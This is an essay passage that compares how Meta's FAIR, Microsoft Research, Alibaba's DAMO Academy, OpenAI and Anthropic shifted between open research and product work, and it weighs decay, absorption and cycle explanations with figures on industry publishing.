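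In the same month, Mark Zuckerberg created a generative AI group to build products, and this group took over later versions of Llama from FAIR. By 2025, only three of the 14 researchers named on the first LLaMA paper still worked at Meta, according to Business Insider, and two of the others had co-founded Mistral, a French competitor. Technology transfer worked unusually well in this case, but it took the project and many of its people away from FAIR. A lab in that position can look less useful a few years later because its best work is credited to others.

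Meta also moved FAIR into Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, in 2022. In January 2024 it moved the lab again, placing it alongside the generative AI group.

### Why Meta built another lab

Llama 4, from Meta's generative AI group, disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta delayed the largest version, Behemoth, and The New York Times reported that the company would abandon it after poor test results, according to Capital Brief. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. Meta also offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Fortune, 2026).

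Wang took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It included FAIR, the product teams and a new lab for the next generation of models, according to a memo from Zuckerberg that Fortune (2025) obtained. In August Wang divided it into four groups, Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months by The Information's count. One of the groups, TBD Lab, trains the large models under Wang himself.

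Reports of the August memo differed on FAIR's new role. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reported that FAIR would continue its long-term research. BTW Media reported that Meta was repurposing the lab to feed its results more directly into the models. FAIR could do both, but its researchers would now find it harder to justify work that TBD Lab couldn't use.

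Two months later Meta planned to cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, while still hiring for the superintelligence team (Roth, in *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division*). FAIR's leader, Joelle Pineau, had left in May, and The Verge observed that Meta seemed to have made the lab a lower priority. LeCun left his post as chief AI scientist in November to start a company, according to Wikipedia's *Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

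These losses are weak evidence that FAIR's research had become worse. The model that failed came mainly from a product group, yet Meta also cut jobs at FAIR. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4. He is not a neutral witness, since he had just left Meta and had argued for years that language models would never reach human intelligence. His scepticism may also help explain why Zuckerberg didn't ask FAIR to rescue the project, since a company that wants to spend heavily on language models is unlikely to give the job to a lab whose best-known scientist considers them a dead end.

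### The models Meta ships in 2026

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*). Muse Wonder, a larger model, followed in October, and the free version of Muse Spark came out three days later. The free version has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. In November Meta added Muse Ember, a small model for routine work such as extracting information from documents. Muse Ember matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

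It is unclear how much of this comes from FAIR. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the new models to a "ground-up overhaul" begun 14 months earlier. If Meta did start again, the models probably contain little of FAIR's work on Llama. But FAIR belongs to the same organisation, and Meta credits "teams across Meta" without specifying what each contributed. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes Wang's appointment as a bet that an outsider could succeed where the established AI organisation had struggled.

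In an interview for Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the models. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). FAIR never had anything close to that budget, so differences between its models and Muse reflect funding as much as the quality of the researchers.

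Zuckerberg also said in the interview that Meta trains its own models instead of buying them because its products need a particular mix of skills, such as understanding pictures and video. Wang's team made these skills a priority from the beginning, whereas researchers at FAIR had mostly picked the problem first and looked for a use afterwards. Dawn Song, Meta's new vice president of AI research, also emphasized practical use, arguing in June that the next milestone was agents that provide economic value (Chow, 2026, *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*).

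Meta has still kept reorganising. In March 2026, a month before Muse Spark appeared, it created another group for applied AI engineering, led by an executive from Reality Labs. A FAIR researcher who began a five-year project in 2022 would have worked under at least three divisions before finishing it.

### Microsoft Research

Bill Gates approved Microsoft's research lab in 1991, and its first director, Rick Rashid, modelled it on a university computer science department. Researchers published freely and chose many of their own problems. Headquarters paid for most of the work. The lab eventually employed about 1,000 people in several countries.

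Microsoft has used a lot of its research, mostly as parts of larger products:

- Flash Fill, in Excel since 2013, works out a pattern from one or two examples. If a user types a first name beside a full name, it fills in the first names for the rest of the column.
- The Kinect, a camera for the Xbox games console, used a method from the Cambridge lab to recognise the parts of a player's body. Microsoft sold 8 million of the cameras in the first 60 days, but later discontinued them.
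- TrueSkill estimates how good Xbox players are, so that the console can match them with opponents of similar ability.
- Static Driver Verifier checks the programs that connect Windows to printers and other devices, which used to cause many of its crashes.

Nearly all of these uses improved an existing product, as DeepMind's did before 2023. They were also spread over time. Static Driver Verifier grew out of research from the lab's first decade, and Flash Fill appeared in its third. That counts against the idea that labs steadily produce less for their owners as they age.

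### Why Microsoft turned to OpenAI

Microsoft Research was also good at AI. In 2015 its Beijing lab introduced residual networks, which let information skip some of a neural network's layers. This made it possible to train much deeper networks, and the transformer and most later language models use the same technique. But when Microsoft needed a large language model, it went to OpenAI.

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models. Even with Google's published description, Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. A month after the email, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The email became public five years later through the US government's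 antitrust case against Google.

Scott complained more about Microsoft's machines and engineering than about the quality of its scientists. The company caught up to some extent. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia trained a language model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but it never became a popular product. By then Microsoft could sell models from its partner OpenAI.

The Information reported that at the end of 2022 Nadella asked Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, why Microsoft had a research lab at all if OpenAI had built its new model with 250 people. One answer is that a firm needs people who can judge what it is buying. Lee and his colleagues tested GPT-4 for months before its release in March 2023, and some of them published a long study of what it could do. This is what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity. It is a real benefit, but Microsoft could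 have had it with far fewer than 1,000 researchers.

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. Microsoft's lack of a frontier model for several years was therefore partly the result of a contract it had agreed to, so outsiders can't use it to measure how good the company's lab was.

### Microsoft AI

Microsoft has since changed its mind about relying on a partner, but it assigned model building to a different group. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, and most of the staff of his start-up Inflection to run a new division called Microsoft AI. In November 2025 the division formed its own superintelligence team (Suleyman, 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*). Ali Farhadi, former head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, now leads that team and has described its long-term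 mission as self-sufficiency (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). According to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026), a revised agreement had left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI by June 2026.

That month Microsoft AI announced seven models for reasoning, programming, images, transcription and speech. In July Microsoft began using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features in its apps (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reported that its Excel model was as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the most common tasks and cheaper to run.

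A firm's own AI model can be worth having even if it isn't the best available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Microsoft spends $1 billion a year running OpenAI's models in Excel, and that 70 percent of this goes on common tasks. If its own model handled those tasks at a tenth of the cost, Microsoft would save $630 million a year and could still use OpenAI's model for the rest. Only a firm that already has a heavily used product can save money this way, which gives a lab with a large owner one advantage over an independent lab.

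In October Suleyman told staff that a larger model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the model underlying GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter as much computing power to train (凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026)). The comparison covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict patterns in text and images. Companies train models further before selling them, and much of the difference between products comes from that later training. Microsoft also ran the tests privately.

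OpenAI's models were still in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, when Suleyman spoke. IntuitionLabs cites commentary that models from OpenAI and Anthropic do the "heavy lifting" in Copilot. Microsoft AI is clearly useful to Microsoft after less than three years, but it has not yet replaced the suppliers it was meant to replace. Microsoft Research's role in buying or building language models has not matched its size or reputation, though its role in other fields still may.

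### Alibaba's academy and the Qwen team

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, announced its DAMO Academy in October 2017, along with a plan to spend $15 billion on research over three years. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, wanted the academy to outlive the company. It worked on quantum computing, chips, speech and language.

Some of the work reached Alibaba's products quickly. In 2019 the company introduced an AI chip that it had developed with the academy's researchers. Alibaba said the chip cut the time needed to sort the roughly one billion product photos added each day from an hour to five minutes. In 2021 the academy announced M6, a language and image model with 10 trillion parameters. Because M6 used only a small part of its network for each word, its parameter count is not comparable to GPT-3's much smaller one.

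Around the end of 2022, Alibaba moved the academy's language, speech and image researchers into its cloud business. The team there released the first Qwen model in April 2023 and soon began releasing free versions that anyone could download and modify. Programmers around the world have since built many thousands of models on them. Alibaba uses Qwen in its shopping sites and assistant app, and sells access to it through its cloud.

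The academy shrank and narrowed its research. It closed its quantum laboratory in November 2023 and gave the equipment to a university. Much of its remaining work is in medicine and chip design, including a program that looks for signs of pancreatic cancer in ordinary CT scans.

Alibaba is the clearest example of absorption among these firms, because its researchers moved into the business that sells their work. It also shows that even a young lab can be absorbed, since the academy was only five years old. Like Google, Alibaba has had trouble keeping the people it moved into central roles. Lin Junyang, the technical leader of Qwen, announced in March 2026 that he was leaving.

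### Companies' share of AI research

If flagship labs in general were turning towards products, their share of published research should fall. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) documents an earlier, long rise in companies' share. The proportion of papers at leading AI conferences with an author from a company rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021.

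In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with a company author was highest between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. The researchers suggest that companies may have become reluctant to publish the work closest to applications as AI became more profitable.

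Companies could have lost share while publishing more papers, because the five conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. The timing of the fall also varies by field. In language research, the share of papers with a company author peaked at 36 percent in 2022, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). The share of AI papers funded by companies fell earlier. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that it was 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, but notes that firms may be moving from conferences to faster ways of publishing.

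The effect on the content of research is also disputed. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies that found AI papers, especially those with company authors, increasingly concentrated on a few tasks and methods. One would expect this if labs were giving up unusual long-term projects. But a 2024 study summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that papers from company teams were more likely than others to be disruptive and highly cited.

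Counts for individual firms depend heavily on the method. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks companies by papers at leading conferences and counts 612 for Microsoft Research Asia, 544 for Alibaba, 98 for Meta and 57 for Google. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) ranks Google Research first in both computer vision and language, with 950 and 808 collaborations respectively. The two papers probably cover different conferences and match company names differently.

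In any case, Microsoft Research Asia leads one of these rankings, and Microsoft still got its most important language models from OpenAI.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic better off without an owner?

OpenAI and Anthropic are research labs whose models are their main products, so they have no separate product group that can ignore the research and no parent company that decides whether to fund it. These two companies have led the AI industry for much of the time since 2022, which could be taken as evidence that research labs do best when no large firm owns them.

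OpenAI's history suggests that independence from a large technology firm is not enough to make a lab practically relevant. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by wealthy donors, and for more than four years it sold nothing. Its best-known results from that time were much like DeepMind's. One program beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and a robot hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube. Few people outside AI research used any of this work. OpenAI became practically relevant after it created a for-profit arm, accepted Microsoft's money and, in 2020, began to sell access to GPT-3.

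DeepMind went through a similar change in 2023 without changing owners. Meta Superintelligence Labs and the Qwen team also release widely used models within large firms. Across all these cases, a lab's responsibility for a product predicts its practical relevance better than its independence does.

A product helps a lab in ways that research freedom can't. Its users show researchers where a model fails, and its revenue pays for computing power. A product also gives managers a reason to concentrate that power on one large project, which Google Brain's system of equal credits had made difficult.

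Independence seems to matter when a new product could damage the owner's existing business. Unlike OpenAI, Google had a search engine to protect in 2022. But independent labs can also be cautious. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, but held it back because it feared starting an AI race. It released Claude to the public in 2023, after OpenAI had started such a race with ChatGPT.

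OpenAI and Anthropic are less independent than their structures suggest. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its stake may be worth more than $100 billion, according to 凤凰网. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. These investors can't direct the labs as Google can direct DeepMind, but the labs need other companies' data centres to train their models.

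OpenAI and Anthropic are also the survivors of a larger group of independent AI companies. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had talented founders, and each had a product or was building one. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively hired their leaders and many of their staff. Comparing DeepMind only with the survivors makes independence look safer than it is.

Independence has not protected long-term research either. OpenAI closed its robotics team in about 2020. In 2023 it created a team to research how to control AI more intelligent than people and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, but dissolved the team less than a year later. Jerry Tworek, one of its senior researchers, left in January 2026 to explore research that he said was hard to do there. OpenAI also publishes much less than Google. A scientist who wants freedom from product deadlines might be no better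 off at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind.

Some founders have tried to run independent labs without releasing a product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is among the companies pursuing AI far smarter than people (Fortune, 2025). Sutskever said at its founding in 2024 that it would release nothing until it had built such AI. Investors have given it billions of dollars, so a lab can evidently survive for a while on expectations alone. The company has had no practical relevance so far, and it is too new to show whether a lab can last this way.

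### Decay, absorption or a cycle?

Between 2019 and 2025, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Alibaba all changed how they got their main AI models, though their labs were very different ages. Microsoft Research was 28 when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, DeepMind was 13 when it merged with Google Brain, FAIR was 11 when it joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the DAMO Academy was about 5 when it lost its language researchers. If ageing had caused the changes, they should have come decades apart.

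A more likely cause is the cost of large language models. A lab that needs a few hundred chips can divide them among many projects, but training a frontier model takes so many that the chief executive has to approve it, and the work then needs a product to justify the expense. Google gave this work to people from its existing labs, while Meta and Microsoft gave it mainly to people from outside.

None of the three hypotheses quite describes what Meta and Microsoft chose to do. At each company, a second organisation took over the most valuable work, and the older lab continued beside it with less influence. To people in the older lab, this looks like decay even if their research is as good as ever.

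None of these labs has completed a cycle of losing its freedom and regaining it. Microsoft as a firm comes closest, having moved from its own research to a partner's models and now back towards its own models, but its researchers' freedom had little to do with either change.

| Lab | Best fit | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Absorption | It runs Gemini, and Google uses far more of its work than before 2023 | Some long-horizon research has grown, and a later return of freedom would make this a cycle |
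| FAIR | Decay, though probably not because of age | A newer team trains Meta's models, and FAIR has lost jobs and leaders | Meta still depends on PyTorch, and FAIR may contribute to Muse |
| Microsoft Research | No clear fit | It kept improving existing products for decades, but others supply the main AI models | A record of its recent product uses could show decay or rule it out |
| DAMO Academy | Absorption | Its language researchers moved to the cloud business, which built Qwen | The academy that remains is a smaller research lab, not a product group |
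| OpenAI | Absorption, without an owner | It went from non-profit research to selling models | It chose the change itself, to pay for its research |
| Anthropic | None | It began selling a model within about two years of its founding | It is too young to test any of the three |
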